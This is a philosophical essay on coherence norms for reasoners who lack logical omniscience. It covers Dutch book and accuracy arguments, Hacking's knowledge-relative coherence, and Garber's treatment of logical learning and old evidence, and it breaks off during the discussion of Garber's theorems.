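# The Logical Induction Criterion as a Coherence Norm for Reasoners Who Do Not Know All of Logic

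## Why coherence seems to require knowing all of logic

The logical induction criterion is a proposed standard of rationality for reasoners who are uncertain about mathematics and logic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) states it as a condition on degrees of confidence that a reasoner revises day by day as it thinks. The condition is that, if anyone may trade with the reasoner at prices equal to its degrees of confidence, no trading strategy that a computer can generate efficiently should earn unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss. The criterion weakens an older condition, the basis of the usual argument for reasoning with probabilities, because only someone who already knew every truth of logic could meet the older one.

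### Credences as prices

A credence is a degree of confidence in a sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard way to give this number a definite meaning is to treat it as a price, an approach that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it does not. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.7 regards 70 cents as the fair price for the ticket and would be equally willing to buy or sell it at that price. De Finetti defined a person's credence as the price at which she will bet, as a fraction of the stake.

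Probability theory then lays down how the credences of one person must fit together. For sentences A and B, and with P(A) for the credence in A, the axioms are these:

1. P(A) is at least 0.
2. If A is a logical truth, P(A) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The terms "logical truth" and "cannot both be true" implicitly refer to a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete assignment of true or false to sentences. A logical truth is true in every world in the set, and incompatible sentences are true together in none. Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms, but always relative to some set of worlds. Most of the difficulty logic poses for coherence comes from choosing that set.

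The oldest argument for obeying the axioms is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own credences, that together lose the agent money in every possible world. Suppose a woman at a horse race has credence 0.5 in "Ash wins" and 0.4 in "Birch wins", but only 0.7 in "Ash or Birch wins". Dead heats are impossible, so the third axiom requires 0.9 for the last sentence. A bookmaker sells her a $1 ticket on Ash for 50 cents and a $1 ticket on Birch for 40 cents, then buys a $1 ticket on "Ash or Birch" from her for 70 cents. She has paid 90 cents and received 70.

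| Winner | Her two tickets pay her | She pays the bookmaker | Balance of ticket prices | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | $1.00 | $1.00 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Birch | $1.00 | $1.00 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Another horse | $0.00 | $0.00 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

She loses 20 cents whichever horse wins, although she thought all three prices were fair. If her third credence had been too high instead of too low, the bookmaker would have reversed each bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a similar method for exploiting a violation of each axiom. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss for someone whose credences obey the axioms. The argument needs this converse because the threat of a guaranteed loss would be no reason to obey the axioms if people who obeyed them faced the same threat.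 Ramsey mentioned the possibility of such bets only in passing, and philosophers still dispute what he meant to show by it.

### From the axioms to the digits of pi

A Dutch book against someone who breaks the second axiom needs only one bet. If her credence in a logical truth is 0.6, the bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on it from her for 60 cents. The ticket is bound to pay, so she is bound to lose 40 cents, whether or not anyone has recognised the sentence as a logical truth.

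Coherence also requires an agent's credences to respect implications between sentences, whether or not anyone has worked those implications out. Suppose that A implies B. Then B is true in the worlds where A is true and in those where B is true without A, and these two cases exclude each other. By the third axiom P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and by the first axiom the last term is not negative, so P(A) can be no greater than P(B). Now take the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, and suppose that it is true. There is no possible world in which 1 + 1 = 2 and the digit is something else, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies the sentence about the digit. A coherent agent must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, which means her credence in a 7 must be 1. If the sentence is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation,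 and her credence in a 7 must be 0.

The digit of pi follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic by a finite calculation, so anyone certain of those axioms has to be certain of the digit, even if facts about pi belong to arithmetic and not to logic proper. Some textbooks weaken the second axiom to require certainty only of tautologies, the sentences whose truth depends on nothing but the words "and", "or" and "not", but this does not help much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person can then satisfy every axiom and still face a sure loss, for instance by betting against "if b has the property F, then something has F". Even the weaker axiom is hard to satisfy. The truth table of a sentence built from 100 simple ones has 2^100 rows, about 1.3 × 10^30, and no known method checks every such sentence quickly. For the rest of logic, no procedure can decide in general whether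 a sentence is a logical truth.

The axioms require logical omniscience, which means certainty of every logical truth and of every logical consequence of what one believes. Garrabrant and colleagues give another example, a computer whose program we know but whose output we do not. If the output depends on a coin toss we did not see, thinking will not help. We have to look at the coin, and we can then use Bayes' theorem to revise our credences. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and we have not done the calculation, there is nothing to observe. In this case thinking alone can and should change our credences, and the standard theory does not explain how, because it assumes an agent who has already worked out every logical consequence of her beliefs.

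The statistician I. J. Good had already seen this difficulty in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). He considered the claim that the millionth figure of pi is a 7. Nobody had calculated that figure, so he thought it natural, at any rate for betting purposes, to give the claim a probability of about 1/10. But his own theory, like most others, "forces us to reject this judgment" in favour of 1 or 0. Good proposed changing the axiom that gives equivalent propositions the same probability, so that it applies only if "you have seen" that they are equivalent. A person's credences can then become unreasonable when they find a proof, without having been unreasonable before. Good thought the matter was more than academic, since chess players and applied mathematicians constantly assume a theorem because it seems very likely. For example, someone may take the latest term of a convergent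 sequence to be near the limit because the last three terms are close together. His proposal is weak because it constrains credences only after a proof is found. Before then, it gives no reason to prefer his 1/10 to any other number.

Leonard Savage, another statistician and one of the main developers of the theory of personal probability, returned to the digits of pi in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit. To comply fully with the theory she would have to compute the digit, which would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. Suppose that the prize for naming the digit is $10 and the computing time costs $20. A blind guess has one chance in ten of winning and is worth $1, while computing the digit first guarantees the prize but loses her $10 overall. She should therefore guess, but the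 reasoning that recommends guessing starts from a credence of 0.1 in each digit, which the axioms forbid. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would end in paradox. Ian Hacking took up the question in the same year and observed that it concerns logical consequence in general, not just pi. He proposed making coherence relative to what a person knows.

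### Omniscience as an ideal

A defender of the axioms can reply that omniscience is an ideal, and that physicists also use idealisations, such as frictionless planes. For many purposes this reply is fair. Someone weighing two hypotheses about a coin after twenty tosses can survey all the logical relations she needs, so the idealisation does no harm.

The ideal of coherence doesn't tell us which of two people who don't know all of logic reasons better. Suppose Anna and Boris each assign credences to the possible values of the 10^100th digit of pi, which is beyond the reach of any known computation. Anna gives 0.1 to each of the ten possibilities. Boris, for no reason, gives 0.91 to a 9 and 0.01 to each of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that we would be suspicious of a reasoner like Boris, and surely we would. But both fall short of the ideal, because neither is certain of the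 right digit and so each is open to a sure loss. Comparing how close they come to the ideal doesn't help, because Boris is closer if the digit happens to be a 9. In that case, a man who is certain of a 9 because it is his lucky number would be closer than either of them, and his credences about this digit would be perfectly coherent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a person who must post odds on a sentence that she knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. Only odds of 0 or 1 give her any chance of avoiding a sure loss, but her evidence may support a value in between. Any credence below 1 in a logical truth exposes her to a sure loss, yet "not all such credences are rationally on a par".

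Another reasoner, Dora, gives credence 0.9 to each of the ten digits, so her credences add up to 9. She could discover her mistake without computing any digits of pi, just by noticing that a digit cannot have two values. Anna has noticed this and deserves some credit for it, but she gets none under a standard that only omniscient reasoners can meet. Reasoners who don't know all of logic need a norm that can distinguish Anna from Boris, and both from Dora, before anyone knows what the digit is.

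### What a norm requires, and why it binds

Even if we had a coherence norm for reasoners who do not know all of logic, we could still ask why anyone should comply with it. It helps to separate this question from what the norm requires, because the same requirement can have very different justifications.

On a pragmatic grounding, incoherence is a fault because of its effect on the agent's choices and their results. The Dutch book argument, in its familiar form, is pragmatic in this sense. The woman at the races has credences that make certain bets acceptable to her, and those bets together lose her 20 cents in every possible world, so she ought to have had other credences. An obvious objection is that she could avoid bookmakers. Partly for that reason, the philosopher David Christensen treats the losing bets as a symptom of a defect in the credences themselves, whether or not anyone ever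 places the bets.

On an alethic, or truth-based, grounding, incoherence is a fault because of how it places credences in relation to the truth. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, calls traditional epistemology alethic because it judges beliefs by William James's two commandments, to believe the truth and to avoid error, and he sets out to judge partial beliefs the same way. He had objected earlier, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, that the Dutch book argument is too practical to justify the probability axioms as norms of belief. The alternative is the accuracy dominance argument. Suppose a man has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and we measure his inaccuracy by squaring the distance of each credence from the truth (1 for a true sentence, 0 for a false one) and adding the results. He scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With credence 0.5 in each sentence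 he would have scored 0.50 either way, so he could have been closer to the truth whatever the weather, and he could have known this without checking the weather. A theorem establishes that, for a wide class of inaccuracy measures, every incoherent set of credences has a rival that beats it in this way. The argument relies on a claim about value rather than on bets. *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection* states this claim in its strongest form, that accuracy is the sole fundamental source of epistemic value for a credence.

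Grounding coherence in accuracy instead of betting does not by itself remove the demand for logical omniscience, because both arguments compare results across "every possible world". Suppose that the 87,653rd digit is in fact a 7, and that we count only worlds that get arithmetic right. Someone with credence 0.1 in a 7 will sell a $1 ticket on it for 10 cents and lose 90 cents in every such world. Her inaccuracy on that sentence will also be 0.9² = 0.81 in all of them, while certainty in a 7 would have scored 0. If we also count worlds in which the digit is a 3 or an 8, she no longer loses money in every world, and certainty is no longer more accurate in every world. Whether the arguments demand omniscience therefore depends on which worlds count, and it is not obvious that truth alone can settle that. Dethier (2022) argues that it cannot, because restricting the worlds in the way the accuracy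 argument needs requires some consideration other than truth.

Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the requirement by limiting the bookmaker to strategies that an efficient algorithm can construct. This does not settle why the norm has authority over a reasoner. For nearly every digit of pi, no one's choices will ever depend on their credence about it. Someone who justifies the norm by its practical benefits has to explain what Boris stands to lose if he never bets on the 10^100th digit, and someone who justifies it by appeal to truth has to explain why Anna's credence of 0.1 is better than his 0.91 even if the digit is a 9.

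## Hacking: coherence relative to what a person knows

Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) starts from Savage's question about the remote digit of pi and keeps most of the standard theory. Credences are still betting rates, and incoherence is still exposure to a sure loss. But Hacking counts a sentence as possible for a particular person if she does not know it to be false, whereas the standard theory counts it as possible if logic allows it. Whether her credences are coherent therefore depends on what she has found out.

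### When "compute it first" is no advice

There is a known method for computing Savage's digit, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation it takes. Hacking adds claims for which nobody knows a method. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Hacking also considers claims from classes that no algorithm can decide, such as claims that a sentence is a truth of first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". Someone may still prove a particular claim in such a class, but nobody can guarantee in advance that the search for a proof will end.

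A theory that allowed only for the effort of computing would therefore help with the digit but not with the other cases. Yet people can have better or worse grounds for confidence in a claim they cannot compute. Hacking thought it quite proper to investigate some logical and mathematical questions by empirical methods, and Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, agrees and gives an example from blackjack. It is a mathematical fact which of several strategies gives the player the best expectation against a house that always plays the same way, but this fact is too hard to derive, so people have estimated the answer by simulating the game on computers. Eells holds that a person's rationality depends on what she does know and how reliable and efficient her actual methods are, not on what she could come to know "in principle".

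A bet on a mathematical claim such as Goldbach's conjecture could stay open for ever, whereas a horse race settles the bets on it within minutes. Hacking therefore uses a contract that pays only when people find out whether the sentence is true or false. Someone who sells a ticket on a true sentence about pi, for example, loses money only if somebody does the calculation.

A drawback of the contract is that the price a person should pay for a ticket depends both on her confidence in the sentence and on how likely she thinks it is that anyone will find out whether it is true. Suppose a computer could find a solution to some equation if there is one, but nobody may ever be able to show that there is none. Even if Clara is 90 per cent confident that there is no solution, she would be foolish to pay 90 cents for a ticket on "there is no solution", since she could be right and never collect. Her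 price would depend on her confidence alone only if someone were sure to find out the answer.

### Personal possibility

Hacking attaches credences to sentences instead of propositions. On the usual understanding, for which he cites Rudolf Carnap, logically equivalent sentences express the same proposition. If we count only worlds where arithmetic holds, "221 = 13 × 17" and "1 + 1 = 2" are true in the same worlds, so someone whose credences attached to sets of worlds could not be sure of the second and unsure of the first. Attaching credences to sentences allows this, because a person can know one formulation of a truth and not another.

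Hacking's proposal depends on what it means to know something. If a person automatically knew whatever followed from her knowledge, she would again be logically omniscient. There are complete systems of first-order logic in which the only rule is modus ponens, which takes us from p and "if p then q" to q. Anyone who knew the axioms of such a system and everything that modus ponens yields from them would know every truth of first-order logic. Hacking avoids this by adopting what he calls the examiner's view of knowledge. An examiner gives no marks for an answer that the candidate could have worked out from her other answers but did not. In this sense a man can know p, know that if p then q, know that modus ponens is valid and how to use it, and still not know q, "simply because he has not thought of putting them together". Daniel Garber later complained about this reliance on knowledge, a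 notion that one might hope to leave out of a theory of credences.

Two of the axioms now become weaker. In Eells's restatement they come to this:

1. If a person knows that A is true, then her P(A) = 1.
2. If she knows that A and B are not both true, then her P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) reads the first axiom more narrowly, as applying only to what the person knows to be a logical truth. The broader wording fits Hacking's purpose better, because he wants to treat ignorance of logic and ignorance of fact alike when judging whether someone is rational.

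The weakened axioms still constrain a person's credences once she has a proof. If she learns that A implies B, and also knows that exactly one of B and "not B" is true, her P(A) can be no greater than her P(B). The same rule required the ideal agent to be as sure of the digit of pi as of 1 + 1 = 2. Here it applies only once she learns of the implication, and until then her P(A) may be greater than her P(B).

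Hacking treats this theory as the least demanding in a series. If we credit a person with more of what follows from her knowledge, fewer sentences are possible for her and coherence requires more of her. The most demanding is what Hacking calls "God's theory", which suits a reasoner who never misses a consequence, and the standard axioms belong at that end of the series. So omniscience is one very demanding standard among many, and a person can be coherent without meeting it.

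The definition of incoherence has to change as well. A bookmaker who has computed the 87,653rd digit can be sure of winning money from someone who has not, just as a bookmaker who has already heard the result of a race can. Neither loss shows that anything was wrong with the loser's credences. For Hacking, a person is incoherent only if someone who knows no more than she does is assured of winning from her. The accompanying theorem, a counterpart of the classical one, is that betting rates are open to such a loss exactly when they break the weakened axioms. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) builds a fuller theory on Hacking's idea, which extends to the argument from accuracy.

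Suppose Anna, Boris and Dora now have credences about the 87,653rd digit, which a computer can check. Dora gives 0.9 to each of the ten possible values. If she knows that a digit has only one value, an opponent who knows this and no more can sell her ten $1 tickets, one on each value, for 90 cents apiece. She pays $9 and collects $1 when somebody computes the digit, so she loses $8. Anna gives 0.1 to each value, and only someone who knew more about the digit than she does could be sure of beating her. Hacking's norm therefore distinguishes Anna from Dora, which the demand for omniscience could not do. But it counts Boris as coherent as Anna, despite his unexplained confidence in a 9, because his credences also add up to 1.

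### Paying for a calculation

Someone who can be coherent without having done any logic might wonder why she should do any. Hacking replies that logic is worth doing when its expected benefit exceeds its cost, and he illustrates this with a man betting on the result of a multiplication in binary notation. The man thinks that one of three answers must be right, and his credences in them are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. He can bet on only one answer. If it is right, he wins $2 for the first or second answer and $4 for the third.

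If he guesses, his expected prize is 80 cents whichever answer he backs, since the first two are each worth 0.4 × $2 and the third is worth 0.2 × $4. If he does the multiplication first, he is certain to back the right answer, although he cannot yet say which prize he will win. His expected prize is then 0.4 × $2 + 0.4 × $2 + 0.2 × $4 = $2.40, which is $1.60 more than if he guesses. Each step of the calculation costs him 25 cents, so he should calculate if the multiplication takes six steps ($1.50) or fewer, and guess if it takes seven ($1.75) or more.

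His credences satisfy the weakened axioms whether he calculates or not. If the multiplication takes seven steps, he does nothing wrong by remaining ignorant of a simple arithmetical truth. If it takes six and he doesn't bother, he has made a poor decision, but he is not incoherent. On Hacking's theory, then, the reason to do logic is expected utility, the average value of an option's results weighted by their probabilities. This partly meets Savage's request for a theory that allows for the cost of thinking.

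The man can judge from the length of the two numbers roughly how long the job will take, which helps him decide whether to do it. Someone looking for a proof usually has no idea how long the search will take. She would need a credence about that, and forming one takes time she could have spent on the proof. Hacking's example gives no rule for when to stop deliberating about whether to deliberate. Garrabrant and colleagues, who construct an algorithm that meets the logical induction criterion, leave the same problem open half a century later, listing among the algorithm's drawbacks that it does not "think about what to think about".

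When a calculation is free, the comparison is simpler. Good showed in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that, by the agent's own expectations, a decision made after receiving free information is never worse than a decision made without it. Write P(e) for the credence that an inquiry will have result e, and U(a, e) for the expected utility of act a given that result. The two options are then worth:

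- Deciding now: the largest value, over all acts a, of Σ P(e) × U(a, e).
- Deciding afterwards: Σ P(e) × (the largest value of U(a, e) over all acts a).

The second figure cannot be smaller than the first because, whatever the result, the agent can still perform the act she would have chosen in advance, and she can switch if another act now looks better. The man with the multiplication gains $1.60 because he would switch in most cases. The reasoning is older than Good's note. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a neglected forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had the result in notes that he never published.

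Hacking treats a calculation as an inquiry of this kind, and he needs his own account of possibility to do so. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, states the theorem for people whose credences obey the probability axioms. If only the worlds that logic and arithmetic allow count as possible, such a person is already certain of the right answer to the multiplication, so calculating it has no value for her. Good's principle therefore gives a reason to calculate only to someone for whom the wrong answers are still possible. Her credences must also obey the probability axioms over those possibilities. The bettor's do, because he knows that exactly one of the three answers is right. Hacking's axioms don't guarantee this for someone who has not noticed how the sentences she is weighing relate to one another.

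Good's principle has exceptions too. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. One is that finding out has no effect on whatever determines the success of the agent's choices. Private arithmetic will usually satisfy this condition, so these exceptions matter little for Hacking's purposes.

### Whether the theory excuses too much

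A theory that excuses ignorance may also excuse bad reasoning. Dogramaci discusses Christensen's example of two women, Kelly and Cherry, who are both rightly confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger. Kelly is also confident that she herself is near a grizzly cub, while Cherry has no idea where Kelly is. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger. Kelly has made a bad mistake, but Cherry has not failed in any way. Christensen uses the case to argue that missing a consequence of what we believe is a different sort of failing from not having heard a fact, whereas Hacking wants to treat ignorance of logic and ignorance of fact alike. On the examiner's view of knowledge, Kelly doesn't know that she is in danger, because she has not put her two beliefs together, so she does not violate the weakened axioms.

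Hacking can reply that Kelly still has every reason to make the inference. It takes a second and her life may depend on it, so by Good's principle she is foolish not to make it, though she is still coherent. The same is true of a student who leaves an easy exercise undone when marks depend on it. This is a good answer for many everyday cases, and it doesn't condemn people who fail to derive theorems they have no use for.

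Under Good's principle, whether a person should calculate depends on how much she expects to gain by it, and she estimates that gain using the credences in question. Suppose Anna and Boris are each offered $1 for naming the 87,653rd digit, and computing it costs 25 cents. Anna expects 10 cents from guessing and $1 from computing first, so the computation is worth 90 cents to her and she should pay for it. Boris already expects 91 cents from guessing a 9, so the computation is worth only 9 cents to him and he should refuse it. If he were certain of a 9, he would expect to gain nothing by checking, even for free. The principle therefore gives the weakest reason to calculate to the person who most needs one. Kelly may be in the same position if it has never occurred to her that a cub could mean trouble for her. The principle also provides no objection to a credence on which no choice depends.

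Dogramaci agrees with Hacking about omniscience. He finds it implausible that rationality requires anyone to produce every possible proof, a requirement he compares to counting the jellybeans in every jar. To explain what is wrong with Kelly, he borrows the philosopher Gilbert Harman's proposal that we should not clutter our minds with consequences that do not interest us, but that if a person is interested in a question, or ought to be, and the answer follows simply from what she knows, she must believe it. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, so she has failed as a reasoner and not just as a planner. Anna has no simple way to deduce the digit, however much she cares about it. This account handles Kelly better than Hacking's reply, since it does not depend on what she expected to gain by thinking. But it is somewhat vague, because Dogramaci leaves "simple consequence"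 undefined and suggests that a full definition might just list familiar rules such as modus ponens.

Eells thinks Hacking's axioms are "much too weak", and he blames the new definition of incoherence. If a woman is unaware that her credences are incoherent, a bookmaker who knows no more than she does will be unaware of it too, and he will not be able to construct the winning bets. Hacking therefore requires only that she not know she is incoherent. Even a simple logical fact counts against her only if she has noticed it. If Dora has never reflected that a digit cannot have two values, Hacking's axioms allow her to keep all ten of her credences of 0.9.

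This seems right about Dora, but a little unfair to the axioms. The woman at the races knew that Ash and Birch could not both win, so her credences break the second weakened axiom even if she has never added them up. The axioms therefore require more than being unaware of one's own incoherence. But Hacking's theorem counts her as incoherent only if her opponent can work out the winning bets from what she knows. That takes some arithmetic she may not have done, and on the examiner's view of knowledge, he might then know more than she does. Hacking must either forbid this arithmetic, which would make Eells's description of the theory accurate, or allow it and say how much the opponent may do.

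Eells would draw the line according to the complexity of the logical facts themselves. A rational person must recognise those that are simple enough, whether or not she has thought about them, but we may excuse her for missing the rest. Alternatively, rationality could come in objective degrees that depend on where a person's own line falls. He says that developing a measure of complexity is beyond the scope of his paper.

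Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, also propose degrees, but theirs measure how incoherent a person is, whereas Hacking redefines incoherence. They use de Finetti's version of the betting game, in which a person names a price for a quantity and must then buy or sell at that price. If the quantity is a mathematical constant, the only coherent price is its true value, so anyone unsure of the value is incoherent. A bookmaker can double an incoherent person's sure loss by doubling every bet, so they measure incoherence by a rate, which compares the loss with the scale of the bets. They offer such rates as a guide for people who are uncertain about logic and mathematics.

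A simple version of the rate is the greatest sure loss for each dollar's worth of tickets. Here it is for credences about the 87,653rd digit, counting only worlds that get arithmetic right:

| Reasoner | Credences | Coherent for Hacking? | Rate if the digit is a 9 | Rate if the digit is a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.1 in each value | Yes | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Boris | 0.91 in a 9, 0.01 in each other value | Yes | $0.09 | $0.99 |
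| Dora | 0.9 in each value | Only if she hasn't noticed that a digit has one value | $0.90 | $0.90 |

If the digit is a 9, for instance, the bookmaker does best against Anna by buying her ticket on a 9 for 10 cents, and best against Dora by selling her a ticket on any other value for 90 cents. The measure ranks people whom the classical theory only classes together as incoherent, but the ranking isn't the one we wanted. Anna does no better than Dora, and Boris is either best or worst of the three, depending on the digit. A different way of scaling the bets might separate Anna from Dora, but if the digit is a 9 it could hardly rank Anna above Boris, because his price is then nearer the truth than hers on all ten tickets.

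Hacking's theory avoids that result only because it gives no basis for choosing between Anna and Boris, which is the main complaint of Garrabrant and colleagues. Hacking does not require credences to respect an implication until someone has proved it, which "leaves open the question" of what the credences should be before then. Dogramaci's additions do not answer that question, since the norms he sketches concern how people should revise their credences as they acquire proofs. Yet mathematicians spend most of their time without the proof they are looking for, and some are much better than others at judging which conjectures to trust.

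Garrabrant and colleagues call Hacking's methods "ultimately unsatisfactory", but they describe their approach as similar in spirit and credit him and Eells with calling for the weaker Dutch book condition on which they build. Like Hacking, they restrict who may bet against the reasoner. Hacking's restriction depends on what the reasoner knows, whereas the restriction in the logical induction criterion depends on how much computing the bettors can do, so Dora cannot lower the standard by failing to notice things.

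## Garber: logical claims as unanalysed sentences

Hacking was thinking of people who have to bet before they finish their calculations. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), starts from a puzzle about how scientists argue for their theories. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, advances a little faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. Astronomers had known this for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that his new theory, general relativity, explained it. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that, on the usual Bayesian account of evidence, Mercury's orbit could not have supported Einstein's theory.

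On that account, evidence e supports a hypothesis h for a person if her credence in h conditional on e, written P(h | e), is greater than her credence in h. The conditional credence is P(h & e) divided by P(e). When she learns e, she adopts P(h | e) as her new credence in h, which Bayesians call conditionalization. But if she is already certain of e, then P(e) = 1 and P(h & e) = P(h), so P(h | e) = P(h), and e cannot raise her confidence in any hypothesis. Glymour also gave the examples of Copernicus, who relied on observations made over millennia, and Newton, who argued for universal gravitation from laws of planetary motion that Kepler had already established.

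Garber separates a historical problem from an ahistorical one. The historical problem is to explain how thinking about Mercury made Einstein more confident in general relativity in 1915. The ahistorical problem is to explain why we still call Mercury's orbit good evidence for the theory, although reading about it again makes no physicist more confident. Garber accepts a counterfactual answer to the ahistorical problem, that the orbit would raise our confidence if we had not known about it. Eells doubts that this works, because a person who had not known the evidence e might never have thought of the hypothesis h, and if knowing e once saved her life, she might not be alive to have credences. He prefers to say that e is evidence for her if learning e at some time raised her confidence in h.

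On Eells's answer, whether e counts in favour of h can depend on the order in which a reasoner learns her evidence. Suppose her credence in h is 0.5, and would be 0.7 given e, 0.9 given another fact f, and 0.8 given both. If she learns e first, it raises her credence from 0.5 to 0.7 and so counts in favour of h. If she learns f first, e lowers her credence from 0.9 to 0.8 and so counts against h. Eells is prepared to accept this, but he also mentions that it can be avoided by comparing her present credence with the one she would have reached from all her evidence except e.

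The historical problem is the one that involves logic. If a theorist builds h to account for e, and knows from the start that it does, his initial credence in h already takes e into account. But Einstein did not build his theory around Mercury's orbit. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, recalls that Einstein wrote of having heart palpitations when he discovered that the theory gave the right figure. Garber argues that in such cases the scientist's confidence rises because he discovers that h entails e. A logically omniscient scientist could never make that discovery, because he would see everything a hypothesis entails as soon as he considered it.

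Garber concludes that a theory with no account of learning logic cannot fully account for learning from experience either. This is a good answer to anyone who regards logical omniscience as a harmless idealisation. Like Hacking, he wants to treat ignorance of logic and ignorance of fact alike. He says it should be no more irrational not to know the least prime above one million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

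### Two models of logical learning

Suppose a scientist discovers that h entails e. Garber considers two models of how she should revise her credences. On the conditionalization model, she treats the discovery like any other, and her new credence in each sentence x is her old P(x | h entails e). On the evolving probability model, which he finds in several of I. J. Good's papers, she sets P(e | h) to 1 and then adjusts her other credences until they are coherent, or as nearly coherent as her imperfect logic allows.

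The conditionalization model fits the usual Bayesian account of learning, but if "h entails e" is true, it is a logical truth, so a coherent scientist must already be certain of it and conditioning on it changes nothing. Garber therefore tries evolving probability first. In this model, coherence is a goal that she approaches as she learns more logic, and she may be incoherent in the meantime. He finds the idea attractive in some ways, but complains that it would place no very strong constraints on a rational person's credences at any given time. The theorems of probability would apply only "at the limit, at the end of inquiry". If her only obligation is to become coherent eventually, almost any set of credences is acceptable today. Defenders of any norm about the long run, including the logical induction criterion, have to answer this complaint.

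Garber thinks we could probably accept this if the model worked, but he has three objections to it. One is that it gives too little guidance. Suppose the scientist has P(h) = 0.4 and P(h & e) = 0.3 when she learns that h entails e. The two probabilities must now be equal. Under the model, she can lower P(h) to 0.3, raise P(h & e) to 0.4, or raise both to 0.6, so the model does not determine whether her discovery counts for or against h.

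Another objection is that the model still treats logic and fact differently, since the reasoner conditions on facts but not on entailments. She could stop conditioning on facts too, but then her response to an observation would be as indeterminate as her response to a proof.

Garber thinks the most serious objection is that the model fails for old evidence. If a reasoner was already certain of e, then P(e | h) was already 1, and learning that h entails e requires no change. Under the model, Einstein's discovery about Mercury should have left him as confident in his theory as before. This objection seems decisive against the model as Garber states it, but it is less damaging to the general idea that reasoners approach coherence by degrees, because under a different rule of revision the discovery might change his confidence.

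Garber therefore returns to conditionalization, and needs an account of coherence that lets a person be unsure whether h entails e. He keeps coherence because he thinks the Bayesian theory would be no more than an idealised psychology without it. He rejects Hacking's proposal to make coherence relative to what a person knows, because he dislikes its reliance on knowledge and thinks it gives "little of the mathematical structure that we want".

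The complaint about structure is the more important of the two. Under Hacking's weakened axioms, if a reasoner hasn't noticed that A and B are mutually exclusive, any theorem that depends on adding their probabilities may fail for her. Garber wants all the theorems, including those that conditionalization relies on, to hold for her credences at every moment.

### A calculator instead of a robot

Garber's solution is to keep the classical definition of coherence and change the set of possible worlds. He argues that the worlds we should count depend on what we want a Bayesian theory for.

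Garber uses the term global Bayesianism for the project of building a scientific robot. The robot would use a single language that could express every hypothesis, every piece of evidence and all of mathematics, and the possible worlds would be the maximal consistent sets of sentences in that language. Since a true entailment holds in all of these worlds, the robot has to be certain of it. Garber finds the project implausible. He doubts that any one language could always be adequate for science, and he observes that practising scientists apply Bayesian methods only to the problem they are working on.

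Local Bayesianism is more like using a hand-held calculator. The user enters the sentences that matter to her problem, together with her credences in them, and nothing else. In Einstein's case there are three:

- h: the field equations of general relativity are correct.
- e: Mercury's perihelion advances by the observed amount.
- "h entails e".

The calculator treats h, e and "h entails e" as atomic sentences, with no internal structure. The user still needs to know what they mean to decide how confident she is in them, or to tell whether an observation makes e true, but she does this outside the calculator. The possible worlds are now the eight ways of assigning true or false to the three sentences. In four of them "h entails e" is false, even if it is a theorem of mathematics. Someone who bets against it wins in some of these worlds, so a credence below 1 does not expose her to a sure loss.

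Garber constructs two formal languages to show that this also works on a larger scale. L contains infinitely many atomic sentences and every sentence built from them with "and", "or" and "not". L* adds an atomic sentence "A entails B" for each pair of sentences A and B in L, and every combination of these with the other sentences. A person whose credences in L* are coherent must be certain of its tautologies, but may have any credence in each atomic sentence.

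So far, nothing connects "A entails B" with entailment. A person could be certain of A and of "A entails B" while rejecting B. Garber therefore adds a condition that he calls (K*):

P(A & B & "A entails B") = P(A & "A entails B").

In other words, she must give no credence to the possibility that A is true and entails B while B is false. This builds in modus ponens. In the example with three sentences, it rules out just one of the eight worlds.

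Three theorems follow. T1 lists consequences of (K*) that we would expect of entailment. If a person is certain that A entails B, her P(B | A) is 1 (provided P(A) is not 0). If she is certain that A entails both B and "not B", her credence in A is 0. If she is certain that B follows from A and from "not A", she is certain of B.

T2 shows that (K*) does not bring back logical omniscience. Some coherent credences satisfy (K*) and give every sentence "A entails B" a value strictly between 0 and 1, except when A is a tautology and B a contradiction, where the value is 0. But in the example Garber constructs to prove T2, the only sentences of L with probability 1 are tautologies, so the example doesn't cover old evidence, where the person is certain of an ordinary fact.

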